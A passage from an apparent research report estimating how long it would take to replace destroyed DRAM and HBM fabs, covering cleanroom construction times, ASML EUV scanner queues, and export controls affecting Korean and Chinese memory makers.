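| Micron, first new Boise fab | September 2022 | September 2022 (ceremony), October 2023 (construction) | October 2025 | Mid-2027 (plan) |
| Micron, Clay, New York | October 2022 | January 2026 | No date found | About 2030 (plan) |

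The next table converts these dates into months, counted from the start of construction for Boise and from the restart for P5, where Samsung had already done some groundwork.

| Fab | Announcement to construction | Construction to cleanroom | Cleanroom to first output | Construction to first output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M15X | 19 from first announcement | 18 | 3–4 | 21–22 |
| Y1 | 7 | 24 | 8–10 | 32–34 |
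| P5 | 2 | 16–17 | 13–19 | 30–35 |
| Boise | 13 | 24 | about 20 | about 44 |
| Clay | 39 | – | – | 48 or more |

Excluding Clay, the time to a usable building varies little, from 16 to 24 months. SK Hynix (2026) plans similar times for its next two fabs, with 23 months from ground-breaking to cleanroom for Y2 at Yongin and 22 months for M17, a NAND fab at Cheongju. Most of the variation in total time comes before construction starts or after the cleanroom is ready.

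Part of the later spread comes from how "mass production" is defined. M15X received its first tools in October 2025, and Park (2026), in *With this year’s memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead*, wrote in January that trial runs would lead to mass production by February. That leaves only three or four months, about as long as a single DRAM wafer takes to make, so "mass production" at M15X probably means that the line had started processing wafers for sale, not that it was already shipping large numbers of chips. Park expected the plant to reach full use, at around 50,000 wafers a month, only in mid-2027, more than three years after construction began.

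M15X also benefited from being an extension of a working site, much smaller than Y1, and used for 1b DRAM, a process SK Hynix already knew well. Boise and P5 are larger, and their owners have scheduled a longer gap between the building and production. P5's dates are less certain than they appear in the table. Most reports give a production target of 2028, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* gives 2029.

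The memory market explains much of the rest. SK Hynix first planned to build M15X between October 2022 and early 2025, according to Han's *SK Hynix to Establish M15X Factory in Cheongju Next Month*. Prices then collapsed, and the company announced the project again in April 2024. ETNews' *Begins expansion of fab M15X in Cheongju next month* (2022) reported that M17 was already on hold because of the market, and SK Hynix now plans to break ground there in February 2027. Samsung stopped P5 in the same downturn. These pauses are weak evidence of how fast a company could rebuild if it badly needed the capacity.

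The present shortage is a better guide because it gives memory makers a strong reason to hurry. Evertiq's *SK hynix to Invest $15 billion in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has brought Y1's first cleanroom forward from May to February 2027. Samsung has cut about six months from the construction of P5. Production at M15X began roughly half a year ahead of the date in the 2024 plan, which TechPowerUp gives as the third quarter of 2026. Urgency and plenty of money seem to shorten projects of this kind by months rather than years.

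### Why building takes longer in the United States

VerWey's CSET study compares 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. It measures the time from the start of construction to the start of production and covers all kinds of chips, not just memory.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
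| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The gap between the United States and East Asia has widened. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days, or 30 months, in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 days and China 675. For fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, the South Korean average over the three decades was 664 days. That may be the best single benchmark for memory, since Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, puts the smallest cost-effective DRAM fab at 100,000 wafers a month. The United States built no new fabs that large during the same period.

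VerWey argues that permits are an important and neglected cause of delay. Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, and air-pollution permits for some large projects took 12 to 18 months. But the 4.5-year average covers federal projects of every kind, and the law applies to a private fab only if the federal government is involved, for example through a subsidy. In 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised fabs from review. State and local governments issue most environmental permits, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* puts the federal Environmental Protection Agency's share at less than 5 percent.

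Permits are also a poor explanation for the averages in the table, because VerWey counts from the start of construction and companies need many of their permits before then. Most of the permitting time therefore comes on top of the 918 days. At Clay, for example, Micron broke ground 39 months after announcing the project in October 2022, after long state and federal environmental reviews. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, has since reported that the fab is ahead of schedule, so first output may come somewhat earlier than planned.

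Some permits slow the work after construction starts. Intel obtained a flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, which let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without a new approval for each. VerWey reports that the permit saved hundreds of business days. A company still choosing and adjusting its tools would face the same approval rules.

Experience probably matters as well. American companies and contractors worked on 22 new fabs in the 2010s, while China built 95. Semiconductor Digest, citing the fab builder Herbert Blaschitz, gives about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 38 in the United States and 34 in Europe. The American and European figures include permits and design, but the Taiwanese figure may not, so the true difference could be smaller. Blaschitz also put American construction costs at about twice Taiwan's.

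SK Hynix is building two plants to package memory chips, which is simpler than making wafers but still needs a cleanroom. At Cheongju, it allowed about 20 months from the start of construction in April 2026 to completion. In Indiana, it broke ground in August 2026 and expects to have the cleanroom 26 months later, with production in the third quarter of 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029*. Samsung plans to take 19 months from ground-breaking to operation for a packaging plant on one of its existing campuses, and South Korea's president has promised quick permits, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026).

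American delays can also have commercial causes. Samsung began building its logic fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2022 and aimed to open it in the second half of 2024. According to The Tribune's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*, trial runs may now start in December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that construction stalled because Samsung lacked committed customers and had yield problems with the process it planned to use there, so the delay is not evidence of slow permits.

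After a disaster, a government could waive many of the permits, which might bring an American owner closer to East Asian construction times, but the government could not supply experienced crews as easily.

### New site, old site or existing shell

A company that has lost a fab will usually take longest to replace it if it builds on a new site. SK Hynix chose Yongin in 2019, but land purchases, permits and a dispute over water helped to delay construction of the first fab, Y1, until 2025. If Y1 produces wafers on schedule, it will have taken more than eight years from the choice of site, with construction accounting for less than three.

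This is why published figures for building a fab differ so much. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chip sector's 'hyper bull' phase driving companies to aggressively accelerate expansion, production* (2026) says a new fab typically takes more than five years. Micron put it at about three in a December 2026 statement, and Hunt gives two to four years to build and equip a fab and bring it to full capacity. The longest figure makes sense for a company that still has to find land and power, but not for one rebuilding on a site it already owns.

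Building on an existing campus saves much of the preparation. SK Hynix picked Cheongju for M17 because it offered the fastest construction, with power and water already largely in place and working fabs next door. A destroyed fab's own plot may be less convenient. Crews would have to clear the wreckage and remove any chemicals from the soil, and engineers would have to check whether the foundations were still usable. In the United States, digging up contaminated soil requires a separate permit. Building on spare land beside the ruin could be quicker, provided that the site's water, gas and power plants survived, because they account for most of the old site's advantage.

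Using a building that already has a cleanroom should be the quickest option. In January 2026 Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a fab at Tongluo in Taiwan from Powerchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker, for $1.8 billion. The site has 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, and Micron planned to expand DRAM production there from the second half of 2027, 18 to 23 months after signing the letter.

Micron began building a NAND fab in Singapore from the ground up in the same month, with the first wafers due in the second half of 2028, according to Dataweek's *Micron breaks ground on new wafer fabs* (2026). Tongluo should therefore start production about a year earlier. The saving is approximate because the Singapore fab will have more than twice as much cleanroom space and make a different kind of memory. Compared with JoongAng's figure of more than five years, the purchase appears to save at least three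 years, but much of that would be time spent on land and permits.

Even with the shell already built, Micron needs a year and a half or more to complete the purchase, adapt the building, install DRAM tools and get the process working. M15X went from bare ground to first output in about the same time, though with a small initial line.

Few such buildings are for sale when memory is short. SemiWiki cites analysts who describe a lack of cleanroom space as the main limit on supply until new fabs open in 2027. A large memory maker may be more likely to find a spare shell on its own land. Korea JoongAng Daily's *P5, M17, Y2* describes a method called "shell first", in which companies put up the frame and outer walls early and add cleanrooms as demand grows. SK Hynix is now doing this. Its finance chief said in October that it would build the frames of its new fabs earlier than planned but open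 the cleanrooms in stages, according to *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"* (정 and 황, 2026). A company that lost a fab elsewhere could fit out one of these shells first, though this would use up space it had meant for growth.

### What can stop the work

All of these schedules assume that the owner keeps building, but Micron paused work at Fab 11E, its project in Taoyuan, northern Taiwan. Han (2026), in *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute*, reported that work on the new cleanroom stopped in mid-October. By early November only minor safety work continued, and Micron intended to freeze the site once that was done, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ABC Color in *Micron paraliza construcción de una planta en Taiwán por disputa laboral* (2026). The project had a budget of $3 billion to $4.5 billion and was due to begin production in 2028.

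Micron was in a dispute with employees of its existing Taoyuan plant, whose union wanted a one-off bonus worth 83 months' pay and a permanent 15 percent share of operating profit, as Infobae reports. The construction crews were not on strike. Some employees stopped work for one day in October, and the existing plant carried on as normal. Micron's executives reportedly worried that any agreement might not last. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan plant construction halted amidst labor dispute* suggests that the pause in construction was also a way to put pressure on the union, since the two sides were about to meet again.

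The union conceded defeat on 12 November and said it would leave the talks, according to The Standard's *Taiwan union ends bonus talks with Micron after 'defeat'*. Another mediation meeting failed on 4 December, and Micron asked for a reply to its pay offer by 7 December. In a statement carried by 聯合新聞網's *美光重申獎酬方案與長期留才承諾 持續與桃園工會對話*, the company said that large investments in a fab often take more than ten years to pay back and need a stable, predictable setting. It wants an eight-year agreement. Han found no date for restarting construction.

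Micron stopped a project during a severe memory shortage, even though the site was undamaged and money was available. It could wait because it has other fabs under construction, while a company that had just lost much of its production might not be able to. But the same concern about a predictable setting would matter a great deal to an owner deciding whether to rebuild where an attack had destroyed a fab.

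## Replacing the machines

By the middle of 2026, ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, had sold nearly all it could build in 2027. If a company lost one advanced memory fab, the last replacement EUV scanner would probably arrive about three years after the order. That could fall to about a year and a half if the company redirected machines it had already ordered for other sites. Replacing most of South Korea's memory capacity would take roughly four to six years, unless chipmakers elsewhere gave up many of their machines.

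### The tools and who makes them

The table lists the main kinds of tools an advanced DRAM and HBM line needs. The counts are approximate because some companies make only a few models of each kind.

| Kind of tool | Use | Number of main makers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Prints the finest patterns | One: ASML |
| Immersion scanner | Prints other fine patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, through a film of water | Two: ASML and Nikon |
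| Deep etcher | Cuts capacitor holes and the vertical channels in HBM chips | Three large ones (Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials), plus AMEC and Naura in China |
| Atomic-layer deposition | Coats surfaces with films one layer of atoms at a time | About six, including ASM International, Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | About five, led by KLA |
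| Stacking and bonding | Joins DRAM chips into an HBM stack | About five, including Hanmi Semiconductor and ASMPT |

Having several toolmakers to choose from helps less than the table suggests, because engineers tune each process step to a particular model of tool. A company that switches supplier has to redo some of that tuning.

Etching is especially demanding in DRAM because the capacitors are tall and narrow. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, estimates that in advanced generations the capacitor holes are about 60 times as deep as they are wide. Patel and colleagues give a higher ratio. HBM chips also need vertical channels 3 to 5 micrometres wide to carry signals between the stacked chips.

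Samsung and Micron bond the chips in a stack one at a time, using heat and pressure, while SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. A company therefore couldn't simply take over a rival's bonding line.

Bonding tools could also arrive after the scanners. Eastmoney's *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机 以支撑先进DRAM扩产 单家投资上限接近千亿* (2026) reports order backlogs of two to three years at companies including Hanmi. But HBM stacking often takes place in a separate building, so a company that loses its wafer fab may still have its bonding tools.

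### How much EUV a DRAM process uses

An EUV layer is a step in which the fab prints one of the chip's patterns with an EUV scanner. The more EUV layers a chip has, the more scanners a fab generally needs for the same number of wafers. *SK Hynix to double EUV capacity with 20 new units* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML puts the typical number of EUV layers in DRAM at five in 2025, rising to between seven and ten by 2030.

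Samsung used five EUV layers in the 14-nanometre DRAM it began mass-producing in 2021, Semiconductor Digest reported at the time. SK Hynix reportedly uses six in its 1c generation, according to Zuhair in *SK Hynix Reportedly Ramps 1c DRAM to Six EUV Layers*. The number in Samsung's 1c process is less clear. TrendForce relays a report of more than five, but Lee (2025) wrote that Samsung was cutting its planned EUV layers by 30 percent to improve yield.

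Micron has relied on EUV much less than the Korean companies have. It used none through its 1-beta generation, which corresponds to their 1b, and used it for only one layer in the next generation. Losing a Micron fab would therefore strain the supply of EUV scanners much less than losing a Korean fab of the same size.

### ASML's output and order book

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) plans to add 30 percent to its capacity in 2027 and is looking into adding another 30 percent in 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 and then 110 scanners a year. It expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and has similar plans to increase that number.

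In July 2026 ASML's chief executive said the company had received almost all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. By October he expected demand to exceed planned output in both years.

ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, including €25.5 billion for EUV scanners, according to its finance chief in MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it sold EUV scanners for about €240 million each. At that price, the EUV backlog would be a little over 100 scanners, or more than a year and a half of output at the 2026 rate.

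Two Korean orders account for much of the demand. In March 2026 SK Hynix announced that it would buy EUV scanners for 11.95 trillion won ($8 billion) by the end of 2027. CNA's *SK Hynix to buy $8 billion in ASML chipmaking tools* (2026) calls this the largest single order that any ASML customer has disclosed, and cites a Bernstein analyst's estimate that it covers 30 machines. The price also includes installation and upgrades, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Commits $8B to ASML EUV Equipment by 2027* (2026).

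Samsung has reportedly ordered about 70 lithography tools, including around 20 EUV scanners, for the first phase of its P5 fab. Newsquawk puts the price above 10 trillion won (*Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has reportedly ordered about 70 lithography tools*). Together with a second order, this would take about a third of the EUV scanners that ASML plans to make in 2026 and 2027.

Reports disagree on lead times for chipmaking equipment. *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (Nam, 2026) gives 18 months to two years for equipment in general. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that delivery times for key tools had as much as doubled and were approaching one year. The two reports may cover different tools. An ING analyst quoted in DonanımHaber's *SK Hynix'ten ASML'e rekor sipariş* says that DUV scanners arrive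 sooner than EUV scanners. Two years seems a reasonable assumption for an EUV scanner ordered at the end of 2026, given how little of the 2027 output is left.

### How long the queue lasts

A simple formula gives the time until the last replacement tool arrives:

**T = L + N/(sR)**

Deliveries start after a lead time of L years. The owner then receives sR tools a year, where R is the maker's yearly output and s is the share of that output that goes to the rebuild, so replacing N lost tools takes a further N/(sR) years. If the owner cannot get an export licence for a tool, s is zero, however many the maker produces.

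Suppose that a disaster destroys 100 tools, the maker produces 50 a year, half of them go to the rebuild, and the lead time is one year. Nothing arrives in the first year. After that, 25 tools arrive each year, so the last one comes at the end of year five:

T = 1 + 100/(0.5 × 50) = 5 years

The wait depends heavily on s, the share of the maker's output that the owner receives. It would fall to three years if the owner received all of the output, and rise to nine if the owner received only a quarter.

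Samsung's order of twenty scanners for P5 is a realistic guide to what one fab needs, or at least the first phase of a large one. The order is a little under a quarter of ASML's planned output for 2027, so one customer can plausibly obtain a share of that size. With R at 85, s at 0.25 and L at two years, the last scanner arrives after 2.9 years.

Fewer than 20 scanners may be needed. ASML's current model can process up to 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wafer has six EUV layers, one scanner running nonstop could handle about 27,000 wafers a month. Real fabs get much less from each scanner because many DRAM layers need longer exposures and the machines stop for maintenance. At a third of that rate, 20 scanners could still support roughly 180,000 wafers a month, about the full capacity of some planned memory fabs.

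The number for South Korea is much less certain. SK Hynix had around 20 EUV scanners in September 2025, including some for research, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025). Deliveries since then may have raised that to about 30. Samsung has more scanners but uses some of them for logic chips, and it doesn't publish the split. If Samsung also uses about 30 for memory, the country has around 60 memory scanners, and a disaster that destroyed most of its memory capacity might destroy 50 of them. The two big orders could raise the total to about 100 by the end of 2027, and a similar disaster would then destroy about 80.

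South Korea accounted for 43 percent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 31 percent in the third, according to Yang and Seol in *ASML 韓 장비매출 2.6배에도…외인, 10월 삼전닉스 11.6조 '팔자'*. These are shares of revenue, not of machines sold, and they cover every kind of lithography system, but 35 percent is a fair starting value for s.

| Case | N | R | s | L (years) | Last scanner arrives (years) |
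|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustration | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| One fab, new order | 20 | 85 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.9 |
| One fab, owner redirects existing orders | 20 | 85 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Most of South Korea, usual share | 50 | 85 | 0.35 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Most of South Korea, other buyers give way | 50 | 85 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Most of South Korea after 2027, ASML fails to expand | 80 | 65 | 0.35 | 2 | 5.5 |

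Building a cleanroom takes 16 to 24 months. If existing orders were redirected to a single fab, its scanners would be ready before the building, so they wouldn't delay the project. With a new order, the first scanners would arrive at about the time the cleanroom opened and the last about a year later. If Korea received its usual share of scanners, half of them would have arrived after 2.8 years, so some production could start long before the last one arrived.

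The same calculation applies to every kind of tool, and a fab can't finish a wafer if any essential step lacks a machine. The other 50 or so lithography tools for P5 look no harder to obtain than its EUV scanners. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, about 250 of them not EUV. A quarter of that non-EUV output would cover 50 tools in under ten months once deliveries started. Lithography tools are also a small share of the total, since a large fab can have 2,000 tools. Most of the others have several makers, but a surge in orders from a whole country could create a queue for those too.

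### What could shorten the wait

Redirecting orders saves the most time because it both cuts the lead time and raises the share. SK Hynix or Samsung could send scanners meant for a new fab to a rebuilt one, but it would lose the planned growth. Some buyers may also have ordered earlier than they needed to. The ING analyst thinks SK Hynix placed its large order early to secure machines ahead of its rivals. ASML also has some freedom over later years, since Nam reports that it is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it assesses whether customers will be ready.

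Getting other companies to wait would be harder. To supply 70 percent of its output to South Korea, ASML would have to withhold more than half of the scanners that chipmakers elsewhere normally receive. Those chipmakers have contracts and the backing of their own governments. But some makers of AI accelerators might accept a delay in new logic capacity if it restored HBM supply sooner.

A fab needs fewer machines if they are faster. ASML plans to introduce a scanner in early 2027 that can process 260 wafers an hour, 13 percent more than the current model. Eighteen of these could do the work of 20 current ones. ASML also sells upgrades for existing scanners, which could raise output at surviving fabs while the owner waits for new tools. Many of the upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install.

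Too few used machines are sold to replace a large loss. ASML sold 25 used lithography systems in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 266 new ones. Most were probably older types than EUV, since chipmakers are trying to buy more EUV scanners and have little reason to sell theirs. Salvage could help more after limited damage, but smoke, water or shock can ruin a scanner's precise optics, and the owner would need ASML's help to check the machine.

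A company could also rebuild with an older process that uses no EUV. Micron made memory chips this way as late as its 1-beta generation, using several DUV exposures and etches to make a single fine pattern. This would be harder for Samsung and SK Hynix, because they already used EUV in their 1a and 1b processes. They would have to develop a new process or go back to an even older one.

A line without EUV would need more etching, deposition and immersion capacity for the same output, which could lengthen the queues for those tools. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV removes 20 to 30 percent of the process steps in advanced generations and raises yield by 3 to 5 percent. A line without it would also produce fewer bits per wafer. The older chips might still be useful in servers and phones, but they wouldn't directly replace the latest HBM. Samsung makes the DRAM for its HBM4 with its 1c process,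 and SK Hynix uses 1b.

### What could lengthen it

ASML can't raise its output quickly, even if a customer offers more money. It had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and a shortage of one part can delay a whole scanner. Only the German company Zeiss supplies the optics for EUV scanners. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to help it expand, according to an unsigned commentary on longform.social, which is a weak source for the exact sum. ASML's own growth plans also suggest that expansion takes years.

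Scanners that survive a disaster would need some of the same parts as new ones, so ASML would have to keep them supplied while it tried to build more. In *다음 세대는 정말 답이 없습니다" 삼성·SK가 싹쓸이한 EUV의 진짜 유통기한* (Han, 2026), a professor at Sungkyunkwan University estimates that parts and maintenance for an EUV scanner cost a quarter to a third of its purchase price every year.

A rebuilt factory would also need enough engineers to install the machines. The professor says installation takes several months, testing takes several more, and finding the problems that appear only in mass production adds further months. He puts the total at 18 months to two years or more, but he is talking mainly about High-NA EUV, a newer type of scanner that prints finer patterns. A rebuilt line with familiar scanners should take closer to the three or four months that SK Hynix needed at M15X, at least for its first machines.

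Diverting a scanner from another customer also frees the engineers who would have installed it. A shortage of engineers is therefore more likely to arise because damaged machines need repair while new ones are arriving. If the available engineers can install fewer scanners a year than the owner receives, their yearly installation rate should replace sR in the formula.

Competition for chipmaking tools would probably increase after a large loss, because memory prices would rise and give surviving manufacturers a strong reason to order more. If the loss were in South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix would also compete with each other, as they already do. Eastmoney reports that each may spend up to 20 trillion won on EUV scanners. Nam quotes an industry official who doubts that supply is a bottleneck yet, because ASML is expanding, but that judgement is based on ordinary demand, without a sudden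 need to replace dozens of machines.

High-NA scanners may create another queue. Samsung plans to use them to mass-produce DRAM from 2028. ASML has sold far fewer of them than standard EUV scanners, so a fab that depends on them could be harder to replace than one built today.

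## Getting machines under export controls

A Korean or American memory maker rebuilding at home mostly has to wait in line for tools. A fab in China may also need permission from one or more foreign governments to import them. Samsung and SK Hynix can get enough American equipment to keep their Chinese fabs running, but so far not to expand or upgrade them. A Chinese company that lost an advanced fab could probably replace many of its etching and deposition tools with Chinese ones, but it would have no proven Chinese substitute for its best lithography scanners.

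### Who needs permission for what

The US Commerce Department issued the main rules in October 2022. Suppliers need a licence to send American equipment, parts or software to a fab in China that makes DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND with 128 or more layers of cells. The 18 nanometres refers to the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring features in the memory array. The department normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned fabs and judges foreign-owned ones case by case. American citizens and residents also need a licence to help these fabs, even when the equipment comes from other countries.

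In December 2024 the department extended the controls to HBM itself. They cover stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM product then on the market. The department also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It replaced the 18-nanometre test with limits on the area of a memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre, which leave less room for argument over what a company calls its process.

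The same package put 140 more organisations, including the Chinese toolmaker Naura, on the Entity List, whose members cannot receive American goods without a licence. YMTC, China's main NAND maker, has been on the list since 2022.

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. It has required licences to export ASML's newer immersion scanners since September 2023, and two older models since September 2024. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023.

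The three countries differ most over maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, including models they can no longer sell there. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service tools in those fabs.

| Owner and place | New tools | Parts and service |
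|---|---|---|
| Korean or American owner, at home | Any permits are routine | Available |
| Samsung or SK Hynix, in China | Yearly US licence with quantity limits; no EUV scanners | Available, but American supplies need the yearly licence |
| CXMT or YMTC, advanced fabs | US normally refuses; Dutch or Japanese licence for other controlled tools; no EUV scanners | Dutch and Japanese suppliers can help; American ones cannot |

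### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

The Korean companies have a lot of capacity at stake in China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* reports that SK Hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM at Wuxi and 30 percent of its NAND at Dalian, while Samsung makes 40 percent of its NAND at Xi'an. If Wuxi also processes about 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM wafers, it handles about 240,000 a month, two-thirds as many as all of CXMT's fabs together.

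These sites once had an exemption that let them import some controlled American tools without a separate licence each time. The Commerce Department withdrew it in 2025 and introduced yearly licences. That August, it said it did not intend to license equipment that would upgrade the Chinese fabs or expand their capacity.

The department has applied this policy strictly in a dispute over Dalian. SK Hynix wants American tools for an empty cleanroom it built there in 2023, and argues that filling existing space is not an expansion. According to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, executives from SK Hynix's Solidigm unit have met department officials nearly ten times since late August. They have linked the request to a plan to build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion. By November the department had neither approved the licence nor formally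 refused it. The two sides were also still negotiating the separate 2027 licence to keep the existing Dalian fab running.

If a disaster destroyed the fab at Wuxi, SK Hynix would need far more equipment than it does for normal upkeep. It could argue that replacing lost tools adds no capacity, but the Dalian talks suggest that officials might disagree or take months to decide. Some of the original models may also be out of production, and the department could treat newer ones as an upgrade. SK Hynix might therefore be better off rebuilding in South Korea, where it would still have to wait for tools but would not have to persuade officials to allow them.

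### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to passing stricter controls under the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), usually called the MATCH Act, which a group of House members introduced on 2 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the version before Congress that spring would have banned sales of immersion scanners to any buyer in China. It also named five Chinese companies, including CXMT and YMTC, and set a presumption of denial for tools, parts and technical support going to any of their sites, which means officials would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to approve it.

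The bill gives allied governments a deadline to adopt similar controls. If they miss it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, on the grounds that their tools depend on American technology. ASML is exposed to those rules because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's scanners.

A later draft from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), extends the deadline for allies from 150 to 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, and would expire after five years. It exempts fabs in China that already exist when the law takes effect and remain foreign-owned. This would normally cover the fabs in Wuxi, Dalian and Xi'an. But it is unclear from the draft whether a fab rebuilt after total destruction would still count as existing on that date, so its owner could lose the exemption when it needed the most equipment.

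Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senior lawmaker whose consent the MATCH Act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

Lawmakers also softened the rules on maintenance. Suppliers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. Under the June draft, officials were expected to judge servicing applications by the same standard as sales, which was a presumption of denial. If they did that, the licence requirement would differ little from a ban for many Chinese fabs.

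The Dutch government opposes the bill even with this change. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said on 4 December that his cabinet had written to Congress, and he called the proposal extremely unwise and unnecessary, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. TradingCenter's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, an Italian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the Dutch would consider ways to resist the law if it passed.

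If the president signs the bill at the end of December and the final text keeps the June deadlines, the new controls would be due by the end of August 2027, or late October with the extension. A Chinese company that lost a fab in 2027 might therefore start ordering Dutch and Japanese tools under one set of rules and have to install them under another.

### What a refused licence stops

The most obvious effect is on new tools, since a single missing type can hold up an otherwise complete line.

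A fab may also be unable to use a tool it has received. Suppliers' engineers normally assemble, connect and calibrate a large tool on site, and adjust it until it gives the right results. The June draft of the MATCH Act counts all of this as servicing, whether the engineers are in the fab or working remotely. The owner might therefore need one licence to import a tool and another to get it running.

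Even undamaged fabs need spare parts. The lasers in DUV scanners wear out, and etchers need new electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and radio-frequency generators, which power the charged gas. The draft lists all three components as possible targets for controls. According to ChinaTalk, the scanner lasers come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether either could still supply them under the act. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of some parts.

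Software is probably a smaller problem for a working line, because a tool can often keep running without the latest update. A rebuilt line would have more trouble because its engineers would have to set up many tools at once and match their results, and the draft's definition of servicing includes software updates, remote diagnosis, training and process adjustments.

Losing visiting engineers may disrupt a fab less than expected, because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the fabs they serve, and in China they mostly hire local people or subcontractors. If the companies left, many of those engineers could keep doing the same work for the fab, probably for more money. Some specialised jobs still need people from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

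Some experts think advanced Chinese fabs would become inoperable within a year without foreign service, but ChinaTalk doubts they would stop so quickly. CXMT and YMTC have kept growing since 2022 without official help from American toolmakers, which supports ChinaTalk's view for etching and deposition machines. Their growth is much weaker evidence for lithography, because ASML has been able to service its scanners throughout. CXMT and YMTC could also move parts between machines, which would be harder for an owner whose whole site had burnt down.

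### Fujian Jinhua after 2018

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company founded in 2016, planned to make DRAM with a process developed by UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. By autumn 2018 it had built its fab and was installing tools for volume production. On 29 October the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. Micron had accused Jinhua and UMC of stealing its designs, and the department said the new plant threatened American suppliers of memory to the US military.

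Engineers from the American toolmakers left within days, and UMC suspended its work on the process. Jinhua missed its planned start of volume production. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the suppliers left. By late 2024 the trade press was reporting that Jinhua was selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM. The company is still too small to appear in the main market rankings.

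Jinhua already had a finished building and many of its tools, the two things that take longest to replace after a disaster, but they were of little use without people who could make the production line work. Jinhua lost its process developer at the same time as its toolmakers, so the export controls on tools explain only part of the delay.

### YMTC after 2022

YMTC was far more advanced when it came under restrictions. By late 2022 it was making NAND with 232 layers, well above the new limit of 128, and Apple had considered buying its chips. American suppliers withdrew their staff in October, and the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List in December. The company cut jobs and slowed its expansion the following year.

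YMTC recovered fairly quickly. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found YMTC chips on sale with about 270 layers. By the second quarter of 2026 the company ranked third in the world by NAND shipments, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

NAND suits a company with limited access to lithography because makers increase its density mainly by stacking more layers of cells, which requires good deposition and very deep etching but not EUV. YMTC also makes the cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, so it can use a different process for each.

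YMTC did all this with its fabs intact. It still had the foreign tools it bought before the controls, and could add Chinese ones gradually as it learned to use them. Its record is good evidence that a Chinese NAND maker can keep improving under restrictions, but weaker evidence of how long the company would need to replace the foreign tools if it lost them all at once.

### CXMT since 2016

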